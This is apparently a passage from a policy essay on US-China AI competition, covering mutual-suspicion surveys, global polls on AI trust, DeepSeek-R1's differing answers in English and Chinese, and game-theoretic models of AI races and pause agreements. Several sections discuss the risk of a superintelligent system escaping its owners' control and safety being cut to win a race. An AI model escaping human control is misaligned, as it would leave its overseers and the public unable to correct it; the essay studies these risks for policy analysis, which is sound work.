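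Sun Chenghao would like China and the United States to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. The risks he means include loss of control over advanced systems, terrorists' use of AI and models whose reasoning nobody can interpret. He doesn't want the two countries to run the world's AI together, and he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Dong Ting, another fellow at the Tsinghua centre, applies similar reasoning to faked videos. When trust is low, each government assumes the worst about anything unclear, so she proposes that the two take a few hours to consult before they respond. She also suggests that countries publish more "authoritative" material for chatbots to draw on, but a state that censors its press would be supplying its own version of events.

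As one would expect under censorship, none of these scholars suggests that the Party's rule itself makes Chinese AI dangerous. They can easily call for cooperation, since Xi does too, but they depart from the official position by treating China as one source of the problem. Some colleagues want both cooperation and Chinese strength. In *Beyond the Thucydides Trap* (2025), Cai rejects the theory that a rising power and a ruling one tend towards war. She proposes "symbiotic competition", in which the rivals also depend on each other, but still wants China to accumulate lasting advantages. Another Fudan article, *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, recommends that China strengthen its ability to fight with AI while promoting international rules for military AI.

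The scholars' practical proposals are modest. Qi wants a channel for reporting AI accidents quickly. Reports would give only the time, the sector affected, how sure the government is of the cause, any signs of deception and the steps taken so far, leaving blame to be settled later. Xiao gives a reason for starting small. She thinks Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomats usually regard trust as a condition for cooperating at all. If an American offered inspections to build trust, a Chinese official might therefore refuse them until trust existed. Reporting that a system had failed would require much less trust from either side.

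## Surveys and experiments on how rivals see each other

The Chinese scholars who see distrust on both sides infer it from government actions and published writing, which are only indirect evidence of what people in each country believe. Researchers can get more direct evidence by asking both sides the same questions, and by asking each side how it thinks the other would answer. Bronfenbrenner had no such data in 1961, but Scott Plous, a psychologist then at Stanford University, collected some on the nuclear arms race in the 1980s.

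### Senators and stand-ins for Soviet leaders

Game theorists usually described the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each superpower is better off arming, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both arm than if both disarm. Each would most like to be the only one with the weapons. Theorists who used this model were therefore assuming that both governments wanted superiority and would take it if they could.

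Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, tested this assumption with survey data from the US Senate and from people standing in for the Soviet political elite. He also reviewed both governments' public declarations. He concluded that each side most wanted both countries to disarm but thought the other most wanted to be armed alone. He called this a perceptual dilemma.

The two models predict much the same behaviour. A government that wants superiority will build missiles, and so will one that wants mutual disarmament but is sure its rival would cheat. The stockpiles therefore can't show which model is right. But the models imply different remedies. Accurate information about each other's aims could remove much of the two sides' reason to arm if both want restraint and don't know it, but it would only confirm their fears if both want superiority.

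Plous's evidence is much better for the American side than for the Soviet side. Senators did not command the missiles, but they voted on treaties and military budgets. The Soviet evidence came from stand-ins, who could only say what they thought Soviet leaders wanted, and from declarations by a government that used disarmament in its propaganda.

Stated preferences may also be insincere. A senator loses nothing by telling a researcher that she would like both countries to disarm. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme to make them, so an American who doubted its declared wish for mutual restraint would have been right in that case. Actions that require a government to give something up are better evidence. In 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles and admit each other's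 inspectors, which is hard to explain if both wanted superiority above all.

*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987), a second paper from that year with the same main title, reported an experiment on how to escape from each dilemma. It compared a strategy of matching the other player's moves with one that began with unconditional cooperation and then switched to matching. The second strategy won more cooperation in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. This makes sense because a player who already prefers mutual restraint only has to be convinced that the opponent does too. The experiment did not test whether any real rivalry is a perceptual dilemma.

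The question remained open after the Soviet Union collapsed. The subtitle of a later paper by Plous (1993), *The Nuclear Arms Race: Prisoner's Dilemma or Perceptual Dilemma?*, still presents the two dilemmas as alternatives. Another possibility is that one side wants mutual restraint while the other does want superiority, in which case the first side's suspicion is correct. Supporters of the democratic-lead argument tend to think that the United States wants restraint in AI and China wants superiority, while many of their Chinese critics tend to think the opposite.

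Australian researchers later asked outsiders about the arms race, surveying federal parliamentarians and members of a chamber of commerce, the army and peace groups. Most answers did not fit Plous's account. The Australian respondents more often saw a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual dilemma, and many thought both superpowers were aggressive and nuclear war was not unlikely.

This result is weaker evidence against Plous than it seems. He had asked what the rivals wanted, whereas the Australians were guessing from a distance. They could see both superpowers building weapons, which either model would predict. If the senators were sincere, the Australians misjudged the Americans as Soviet leaders supposedly did. But outsiders have less reason to flatter either side, and perhaps they noticed a desire for superiority that the senators would not admit. The same doubt applies when people in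 Kenya or Indonesia judge American and Chinese AI, since they can be neutral without knowing what either government intends.

### The South China Sea and Hawaii

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024) ran a matched survey experiment on the American and Chinese publics for *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*. They wanted to know whether ordinary people think in the way that produces a security dilemma, and whether imagining the other side's view helps. They collected their data in 2016, using two imaginary confrontations, one in the South China Sea and the other in Hawaii. The fullest account of these details is in Abbe (2026), *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph.

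Respondents in both countries thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively. This mirror image comes from a far better study design than Bronfenbrenner's conversations. However, Chinese respondents judged American intentions much more harshly than Americans judged Chinese ones.

Kertzer and his colleagues asked some respondents to consider how the other side saw the situation before choosing a response. This made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own. Chinese respondents instead took the American step as a sign of weakness and became more inclined to escalate. The researchers conclude that scholars have overstated how much empathy calms a conflict.

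Existing beliefs about the rival could explain the Chinese reaction. Someone who believes a rival is aggressive will imagine aggressive motives when trying to see things from its side, and will assume that if it backs down, it probably had to. The effect may therefore depend more on these beliefs than on nationality, and Americans with an equally dark view of China might react the same way.

By now there may be more such Americans. In the polls Abbe cites, the share who called China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024. Opinion has softened since. In 2026, 27 percent viewed China favourably, up from 14 percent in 2023, but 71 percent still viewed it unfavourably. Abbe suggests that Americans may now lean towards escalation much as the Chinese respondents did. This prediction is plausible, but confirming it would require repeating the experiment with new respondents.

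*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reanalyzes data from earlier surveys and experiments in China and the United States to study Chinese opinion on the South China Sea. It finds, by contrast, that taking the other side's perspective reduces the wish to escalate. Nationalism consistently predicted hawkish views, especially among people who thought the other side's motives were hostile. The two findings on perspective taking could both be true if it calms people on average but makes them more hawkish when the rival has just made a concession. Until someone tests that, it would be rash to say that Chinese people in general become more hawkish when they think about American fears.

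The evidence for the basic pattern of mutual suspicion is stronger. For *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (2025), Bell and Quek ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that theorists expect to reduce fear: that defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, that the two economies depend on each other, that nuclear weapons deter attack, and that the other side is also afraid. None of these prompts easily changed how threatened respondents felt.

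The failure of the fourth prompt is the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to dispel a mirror image by pointing it out. The failure of the first may matter less for AI, since a model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so a government could not easily offer that reassurance anyway.

A smaller experiment had more hopeful results. Researchers showed 127 American adults real CNN interviews with experts, some presenting economic ties with China as good for the United States and others presenting them as bad. In the tasks that followed, participants who saw the positive interviews launched fewer pre-emptive strikes against Chinese opponents, while those who saw the negative ones became angrier and launched more. The strikes were mainly defensive. Vivid interviews may affect people more than a line in a questionnaire, or people's behavior may be easier to change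 than how threatened they feel. But the sample was small and included only Americans.

### Why trying harder may not help

Even sincere efforts to understand an opponent's fears often fail. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, tested this with 839 Americans on two issues, climate change and illegal immigration. Half rated how threatened they felt by one of the issues in nine respects, such as physical harm or financial loss. The other half guessed the ratings of people concerned about it. Landau-Wells then compared the guesses with the real answers and with answers chosen at random.

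People who thought the issue dangerous themselves guessed fairly well, but those who didn't were no more likely than chance to give a plausible answer. Their wrong guesses still tended to be closer to the truth than random ones, so they were evidently trying but misunderstood the people they were thinking about. Belonging to the same party did not explain the difference, and thinking first about the others' emotions did not help.

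The respondents were all from one country and had no reason to see one another as military enemies, so their task should have been easier than that of an American official trying to understand why China fears American AI. If the result carries over, an official who considers American leadership harmless will probably guess wrong about what worries people in Beijing. He may think they fear losing exports when they actually fear cyberattacks or losing access to chips in a crisis. A Chinese official who considers the Party's power benign would have the same trouble understanding American fears.

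In a 2012 experiment by Daniel Ames and colleagues, which Abbe describes, Americans said they wanted both sides to reduce military activity in the South China Sea, but generally assumed that Chinese citizens would rather escalate. This closely resembles the American half of Plous's perceptual dilemma. The study did not ask Chinese citizens what they preferred, so it can't show whether the other half holds. Americans who felt similar to Chinese people assumed that the Chinese shared their own preferences, while those who felt different relied on a stereotype of the Chinese as competitive and eager to dominate.

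### American and Chinese biases

The two publics seem to make the same mistake, but Abbe argues that they also misread each other in different ways. She draws on decades of laboratory work comparing Western and East Asian observers. Its best-known finding is that Westerners tend to explain people's behavior by their character, while East Asians also consider their circumstances. In reporting murders, for instance, American newspapers dwelt on the killer's personality and Chinese newspapers on the situation. In an experiment, Americans expected someone who had helped before to help again, even when helping would mean breaking another commitment, while Koreans took that commitment into account.

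An American with this habit might attribute Chinese spending on AI to a desire to dominate, and overlook the role of chip controls and the fear of dependence. The habit also affects how Americans read Chinese texts. In one line of research, Americans who knew that a speaker had been paid to argue for a position still assumed that he believed it. Readers of the *Global Times* could easily make the same error.

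Chinese writing about the United States doesn't fit the laboratory finding very well. Writers who attribute chip controls or spying to American "hegemony" are explaining them by America's character, not its circumstances. Abbe reports an experiment by Chi-yue Chiu and colleagues that may explain the mismatch. Participants who strongly wanted a quick and firm answer fell back on the explanation customary in their culture, which was an individual's character for Americans and a group's character for Chinese participants. "Hegemony" explains events by a group's character. Chinese scholars need not settle for that explanation, as Cai Cuihong shows in a careful account of what Nvidia, Anthropic and the two American parties each want.

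Americans also seem more likely to forget that other people can't see everything they can. In one experiment, students moved objects around a grid on instructions from a partner who couldn't see some of the objects. Sixty-five percent of the American students asked for clarification or moved the wrong object, but only one of the Chinese students did, and only once. But British and Taiwanese adults showed much the same biases as each other in a similar test. Abbe believes Chinese observers have a slight advantage overall in understanding other people's behaviour.

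That is hard to reconcile with the 2016 experiment, in which Chinese respondents were the more suspicious side. This may be partly because East Asians adjust more readily to the views of friends, but not necessarily of strangers. Competition may explain more of the difference. Students in Zhejiang province played a game in which they could send money to a partner. Thinking about the partner's perspective made them more generous when the game was cooperative and less generous when it was competitive. Western negotiators behave similarly, and competition can even make those who take the other side's perspective more willing to lie. Abbe calls this a paradox because people most need to understand their opponents in the conditions that make it hardest to do so.

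In a simulated arms race among Canadians, a player who considered the enemy's perspective tended to gain at the enemy's expense, but pairs in which both players did so reached more peaceful outcomes. Sharing the enemy's feelings was associated with losses for the individual and fewer peaceful outcomes for the pair. These results favour talks in which each government explains what it thinks the other wants and lets the other correct it, but they give little support to appeals for sympathy.

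Power also makes people worse at understanding the perspective of those with less of it. Abbe applies this finding to China, which has become more assertive towards Japan and the Philippines as it has grown stronger. The finding applies equally to whichever country leads in AI, currently the United States.

Abbe herself says these generalisations need caution. Journals are more likely to publish differences than similarities, so the literature probably exaggerates the contrast. One team gave Americans and Chinese people 12 cognitive tasks under standard conditions and found very few differences. There is also variation within China, where people from the rice-growing south handle conflict differently from those in the wheat-growing north. The studies mostly reached educated Chinese people, and the research barely covers incentives and institutions. An official in China's industry ministry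 may think about circumstances as flexibly as a student in Zhejiang and still write "hegemony" because his superiors expect it.

### Polls on AI

None of these experiments concerned AI. Pollsters have asked about AI, but usually not whether it would be safer under Chinese leadership. In the spring of 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median share across the countries was 53 percent for the European Union, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

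On these figures, neither the United States nor China has persuaded the rest of the world that AI is safe in its hands, although the United States has done somewhat better. The European Union was the most trusted of the three, and it has the fewest leading AI companies. People may admire European regulation, or they may find it easier to trust a power that isn't trying to win the AI race. Either way, the poll gives little support to version 3, the claim that Chinese leadership makes AI safer. But more than half of the countries polled were military allies of the United States. Pew polled Indonesia, which has joined China's new AI organisation, but not Pakistan, Kazakhstan or Laos, which have also joined and where people might have answered differently.

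Trusting a government to regulate AI is also different from wanting it to lead. A Brazilian could distrust both Washington and Beijing as regulators and still prefer one of them to build the most powerful systems first. Pew did not ask about war, surveillance or loss of control, so its results can't show which danger people had in mind.

Among Americans, 44 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not. In India, 89 percent trusted their own government to do so. A Gallup poll from the same year found that 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 percent preferred speed. Treasury Secretary Bessent's view that a Chinese lead is a greater risk than AI safety therefore does not simply reflect public opinion. But Gallup did not ask people to choose between those rules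 and staying ahead of China, which is the choice American politicians usually describe.

Pew did not poll in China, but other surveys have found that Chinese people are far more positive about AI itself than Americans are. In a survey that the public relations firm Edelman published in 2025, 72 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans. A 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos found that 83 percent of Chinese respondents and 39 percent of Americans thought AI products and services did more good than harm.

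This optimism makes version 4, that China must get ahead first for safety's sake, look less likely to have a large following. People who believe AI is mostly beneficial have less reason to think that safety depends on who reaches some decisive point first, though they might still think so if they trusted Chinese AI and feared American AI. The pollsters did not ask Chinese respondents whether AI would be safer if China led, so these polls can't show how many people hold version 3 or version 4.

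If a pollster asked people in China about Chinese leadership in AI, the answers would be hard to interpret. In a 2024 article in *The China Quarterly*, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported that more than 90 percent of the Chinese citizens they surveyed said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. Support fell to between 50 and 70 percent in a list experiment, a more private method in which respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones. A direct question about AI would probably also attract patriotic answers from people who were unsure.

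Randomised experiments such as the one by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek are less affected by this problem. If fear makes respondents sound more patriotic, it should affect those who took the American perspective about as much as those who did not, so the difference between the two groups is still informative. The overall level of hostility is less reliable. Some of the gap between Chinese and American suspicion in 2016 may reflect what Chinese respondents thought it was safe to say.

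Pollsters could adapt Plous's method to AI by asking Americans and Chinese people to rank four outcomes: both countries limit their most powerful AI, neither does, only the United States does, or only China does. Each group would then guess how the other had ranked them. If both publics ranked mutual limits first but expected the other to prefer that only its rival be limited, that would be evidence of a perceptual dilemma over AI. Pollsters could use a list experiment to estimate how many of the Chinese answers were sincere.

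### What DeepSeek-R1 answers in two languages

Language models can't substitute for a poll of Chinese citizens, even though they will answer questions that citizens might avoid. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, in English and in Chinese, which country would lead the AI race. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight Chinese model that normally writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

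In English, the model produced a balanced answer after 33 seconds of reasoning. It put the United States ahead in research, private business and control over chips, and described China as the strongest challenger. It added that the United States might lead in the newest technology and China in practical uses. Many Chinese commentators would agree with that point.

In Chinese, the model wrote no reasoning, and its answer did not name a winner. The answer praised China's openness and cooperation, credited the country's achievements in AI to the leadership of the Communist Party, and described them as a sign of "the superiority of the socialist system with Chinese characteristics". It ended with the hope that China would work with other countries to promote the "healthy and orderly development" of AI. The answer closely resembles the official texts meant for foreigners, since it celebrates Chinese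 success without calling for anyone to accept Chinese leadership, and it does not claim that AI would be safer if China led.

The most likely explanation is the model's training. Since 2023 Chinese regulations have required AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and developers have good reason to train their models to give safe answers on political subjects. The missing chain of reasoning also suggests that the model had learned a stock reply. The same thing happened when Marjanović and colleagues asked whether a rich imaginary country called Auroria should share clean energy technology with a hostile neighbour. The Chinese answer began by explaining China's climate policy, although the question had not mentioned China.

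Censorship explains only part of the difference between languages, because a model's answers also reflect the assumptions of its training texts in each language. When the researchers asked in Hindi how to seek the blessing of one's elders, the model described Indian customs, and when they asked in Chinese, it described Chinese ones. Its favourable answers about American AI in English also come from its training and are no more neutral than its answers in Chinese.

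The researchers wrote only a few questions themselves, including the one about the AI race, and they compared the answers by reading them rather than by counting. The example therefore shows that one model could give very different answers in two languages, but not how often Chinese models do this or how many Chinese people agree with the Chinese answer. Such answers could still affect public opinion if millions of people come to rely on Chinese models for information about world affairs.

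### From the public to the leadership

Leaders, rather than models or the public, decide how China and the United States will use AI, so it matters whether leaders think as their citizens do. In "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" (2022), Kertzer combined 162 pairs of experimental results, each comparing political elites with the general public. The two groups responded more similarly than political scientists tend to assume. Where their attitudes on foreign policy differed, it was often because elites have a different mix of backgrounds rather than because they know more.

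Experiments on ordinary people are therefore better evidence about leaders than they seem. They are still weaker evidence about Chinese leaders than about American ones, because researchers have no comparable access to the Politburo. A Chinese leader also reads intelligence reports that the public never sees, and has spent decades in a party that selects and trains its members. These experiences might make him more suspicious of the United States than the average citizen is, or more aware of the harm a confrontation would do.

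Leaders also decide in groups. In three large experiments, Kertzer and other colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish policies, and that more diverse groups did little better. In another experiment, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and they revised it less in response to new information. A committee in Washington or Beijing that is convinced its rival is determined to dominate AI may therefore be harder to reassure than any one of its members.

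Surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public in the United States between 2004 and 2024 show that the elites systematically overestimated how isolationist the public was. Kertzer and his co-authors trace the error mainly to stereotypes. If American officials can misjudge voters whom they meet and poll constantly, their confident claims about what China wants deserve some doubt.

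Surveying elites directly avoids generalising from the public, but it again raises the question of whether respondents are sincere. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy and national security professionals and surveyed nearly 500. Their views on China varied noticeably, although critics complain of a rigid consensus. But many perceived "groupthink" or "hawkflation", a pressure to sound tougher on China. Public statements from Washington may therefore make American opinion look more uniform and more hostile than it is. This distortion is probably greater in Beijing, because Chinese scholars who depart from the official line risk much more than being passed over for promotion.

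Swaine, Odell and colleagues (2013), in *U.S.-China Security Perceptions Survey*, surveyed elites and the public in both countries, and the report's co-authors included Luo Yuan, a retired Chinese general known for his hawkish opinions. A similar survey about AI would be harder to run now that the two governments trust each other less. Researchers would still not reach Xi or the American president, but they could ask the people who write the two leaders' briefings what they think the other side would do with a lead in AI.

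## What happens when both sides act on the belief

If people in Washington and Beijing each believe that AI would be more dangerous under the other country's lead, both governments have a reason to race, and racing may produce some of the danger they fear. Two examples show how this could happen, using illustrative numbers that are not estimates for the United States or China.

### Two governments that would both rather hold back

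In the first illustration, each government either restrains its most advanced AI or races. The table shows how one government values each outcome, and the other government has the same preferences.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain | 4 | 1 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

Each government would most like both to hold back, which is worth 4 to it, and would least like to hold back alone, which is worth 1. Racing is worth 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if the rival also races. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if *p* is greater than one half.

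Suppose each government wrongly thinks the other would most like to race alone. Each expects the other to race, so each races too, and both get 2 when they could have had 4. This is the perceptual dilemma that Plous thought he had found in the nuclear arms race.

A prisoner's dilemma swaps the 4 and the 3, so that racing alone is the best outcome. Restraint is then worth 1 + 2*p* and racing 2 + 2*p*. Racing is better by 1 whatever the rival does, so even complete trust would not make restraint the better choice. That would take an agreement that penalizes cheating.

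Reassurance is difficult even in the first illustration, because a government must believe both that its rival prefers mutual restraint and that the rival trusts it enough to act on that preference. If it is 70 percent sure of the first and, supposing the first is true, 70 percent sure of the second, *p* is only 49 percent, so it races. Dread of the rival also raises the value of *p* needed for restraint. If holding back alone were worth −1 instead of 1, the government would hold back only if *p* were at least 75 percent.

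### Whether the real race has these payoffs

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a game of the first kind, which it calls a trust dilemma. It accepts the racers' own premises that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. On those premises, a country about to lose the race has reason to attack the leader's data centres. A system that could defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control, and whoever commanded it could probably ignore courts and elections at home. A state that understood these risks would race only if it expected others to.

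The argument works only if both governments see the dangers, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, calculates how likely it would have to be for the argument to hold. Suppose winning is worth *W*, a catastrophe does harm *D* to everyone, and the winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability *q*. If nobody builds the AI, everyone gets zero. A country then prefers racing alone to a mutual pause only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Below the threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the game has the structure of the first illustration.

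The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to the rival. Fear of China, or of America, therefore cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, though it does raise the level of trust needed for restraint.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, is less hopeful. It models two identical countries, exactly one of which will build AGI. Each chooses between a normal programme and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. The countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the risks. When the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology,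 could also create conditions for cooperation. But the 2025 model gives both countries the same view of the benefits and risks, so neither can think itself the safer one.

### When each side trusts only itself

The second illustration restores that belief, with each side putting the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent if it leads and 30 percent if its rival leads. If both are equally likely to lead, each side puts the overall risk at 17.5 percent.

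Suppose one side can raise its chance of leading to 60 percent by cutting corners on safety. By its own estimates, this lowers the overall risk as long as 60 percent of its new risk plus 40 percent of the rival's 30 percent is below 17.5 percent. It could therefore accept a risk from its own AI of up to about 9.2 percent, nearly double the original 5, and still believe it is making the world safer. This reasoning depends entirely on the difference between its estimates of the two sides' risks. If it thought the rival's risk was also 5 percent, it would accept no increase.

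The rival reasons in the same way. When both cut corners up to that limit, the odds of leading return to even, and each side puts the overall risk at about 19.6 percent, higher than its estimate before either cut corners. The true figure could be higher, because each side still puts the rival's risk at 30 percent even though the rival has cut corners too. An observer who thought both sides started at 5 percent would see the overall risk rise to 9.2 percent.

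Being right would not help either side much. If American AI really carried a 5 percent risk and Chinese AI a 30 percent risk, both sides acting on the belief would still leave the Americans worse off, unless they could pull ahead in a way China could not match.

Self-exception can also change which game the two sides are playing. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side prefers racing alone to a mutual pause when it puts its own risk of catastrophe below 10 percent. A side that estimates its risk at 5 percent therefore prefers to race, but it would prefer the pause if it thought its own programme was as dangerous as its rival's. When both governments make this exception for themselves, they would still race even if diplomats convinced each that the other was sincere, because each believes its own programme is safer. Evidence about the safety of their own systems would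 be more likely to change their minds.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that two players will race however large the catastrophe is, even if neither player considers itself an exception to the danger. The catastrophe would hit both of them whoever caused it, so its size doesn't affect either player's choice between going first and going second. This reasoning is reasonable for a player who is sure the rival will go ahead anyway, but the size of the catastrophe does matter if both might stop.

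### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

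A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The effect of enmity is easiest to see when the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and has chosen safety level *s*. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its safety level is the chance that its AI will work, so this is also the value of winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity. The follower accepts second place only if this is at least as much as it would get by overtaking, so the leader can stay ahead only with a safety level of Δ/*e* or lower. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level as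 high as 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. With an enmity of 1, the limit falls to 0.3, and the chance of disaster is at least 70 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but this calculation uses only the follower's. How careful a leading American team could be without falling behind would therefore depend on how much China feared an American victory, whether or not that fear was justified.

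With two teams and a maximum capability of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Danger rises with enmity between the teams in every row of the table. Surprisingly, it is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does one that knows its rival is close behind.

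Enmity rises on both sides when each sees danger in the other's leadership in AI but not in its own. An American who thinks a perfectly obedient Chinese AI would make the Communist Party impossible to remove from power puts a low value on Chinese success. A Chinese official who expects American AI to enforce hegemony puts a similarly low value on American success. That official needs to hold only version 1, the complaint that American dominance is dangerous, so it is not very reassuring that few Chinese writers hold version 4, the claim that China must get ahead first for safety's sake.

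Believing that the rival is careless has a similar effect. In the second illustration, each side thinks its own victory would avoid catastrophe 95 percent of the time and the rival's only 70 percent. Even a side that would be equally happy with a safe Chinese or a safe American AI therefore values the rival's victory at about 74 percent of its own, as a team with an enmity of 0.26 would. The illustration departs from the original model, in which teams judge each other's precautions correctly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

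### Luck, secrecy and democracy

In the original model, the state with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a weaker state sometimes wins. It calls a race decisive when a small lead almost guarantees victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skimping on safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more. Enmity between states still reduces safety in this version of the model.

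Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when a race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins, it is more dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. Otherwise openness is safer, because states that discover they are far apart compete less hard. The paper's example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, while they had 40.

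They also consider the case where democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, as supporters of the democratic-lead argument would expect. A democracy in the model is then more careful than an autocracy, but it takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting. Racing therefore removes part of the advantage that was supposed to justify the race. They base the idea that democracies are more careful on research on military casualties, which may not apply to AI.

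Racing could increase the danger even if nobody cut a safety budget. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that researchers use each generation of AI to study how to make AI safe. If new generations arrive twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each one, and they know less about safety when AI reaches any given level of capability.

Newer models let the players watch each other and change speed, and some of the results are more hopeful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance while a safety threshold rises steadily. Both face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader stops to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might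 also apply to the United States and China.

Secrecy makes pacing harder in their model, since a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before the other responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that when risk is high, each firm would stop if and only if its rivals did. When firms cannot see clearly whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on how far the frontier is above the threshold, not on which firm is ahead. If each firm believed its own lead was the safe one, they would presumably find it harder to stop.

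### When one country is behind

The two illustrations treat the countries as equals, but American models are ahead. A large gap can reduce risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a lagging state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report from related work that a larger gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind in a simulated AI race also led to unsafe development. Supporters of a large American lead tend to assume that it would reduce risk, but this is least likely if China regards an American victory as a disaster.

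Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks whether unequal countries could agree to pause even in a true prisoner's dilemma. In his main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other does not respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Inspectors need only about a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time to remove the gain from cheating. A country that cheats then expects 32 percent of 1.0 plus 68 percent of 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no more than it gets by pausing.

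Self-exception would make such an agreement harder to keep. A government sure that its own breakout would be safe might value it at 4 instead of 3.2, and inspectors would then need a 50 percent chance of catching the breakout.

The agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of its progress comes from the leader's ideas and it has fewer left to learn from as the gap closes. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years a follower that cheated could catch up in less than six months, which leaves less time to respond. The two countries can sustain cooperation for about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Gan says there is no evidence to guide some of the values behind these payoffs, so the months are not a forecast.

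### More than two developers

Both countries have more than one AI developer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though few could compete at the frontier today. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually increases the danger. When enmity and maximum capability are both 1 and teams have no information, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent with two teams to 80 percent with five.

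Companies can also race without any foreign rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories competing for a commercial prize. In the model, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. Six American AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence in September 2026, but it provides for safety audits and sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

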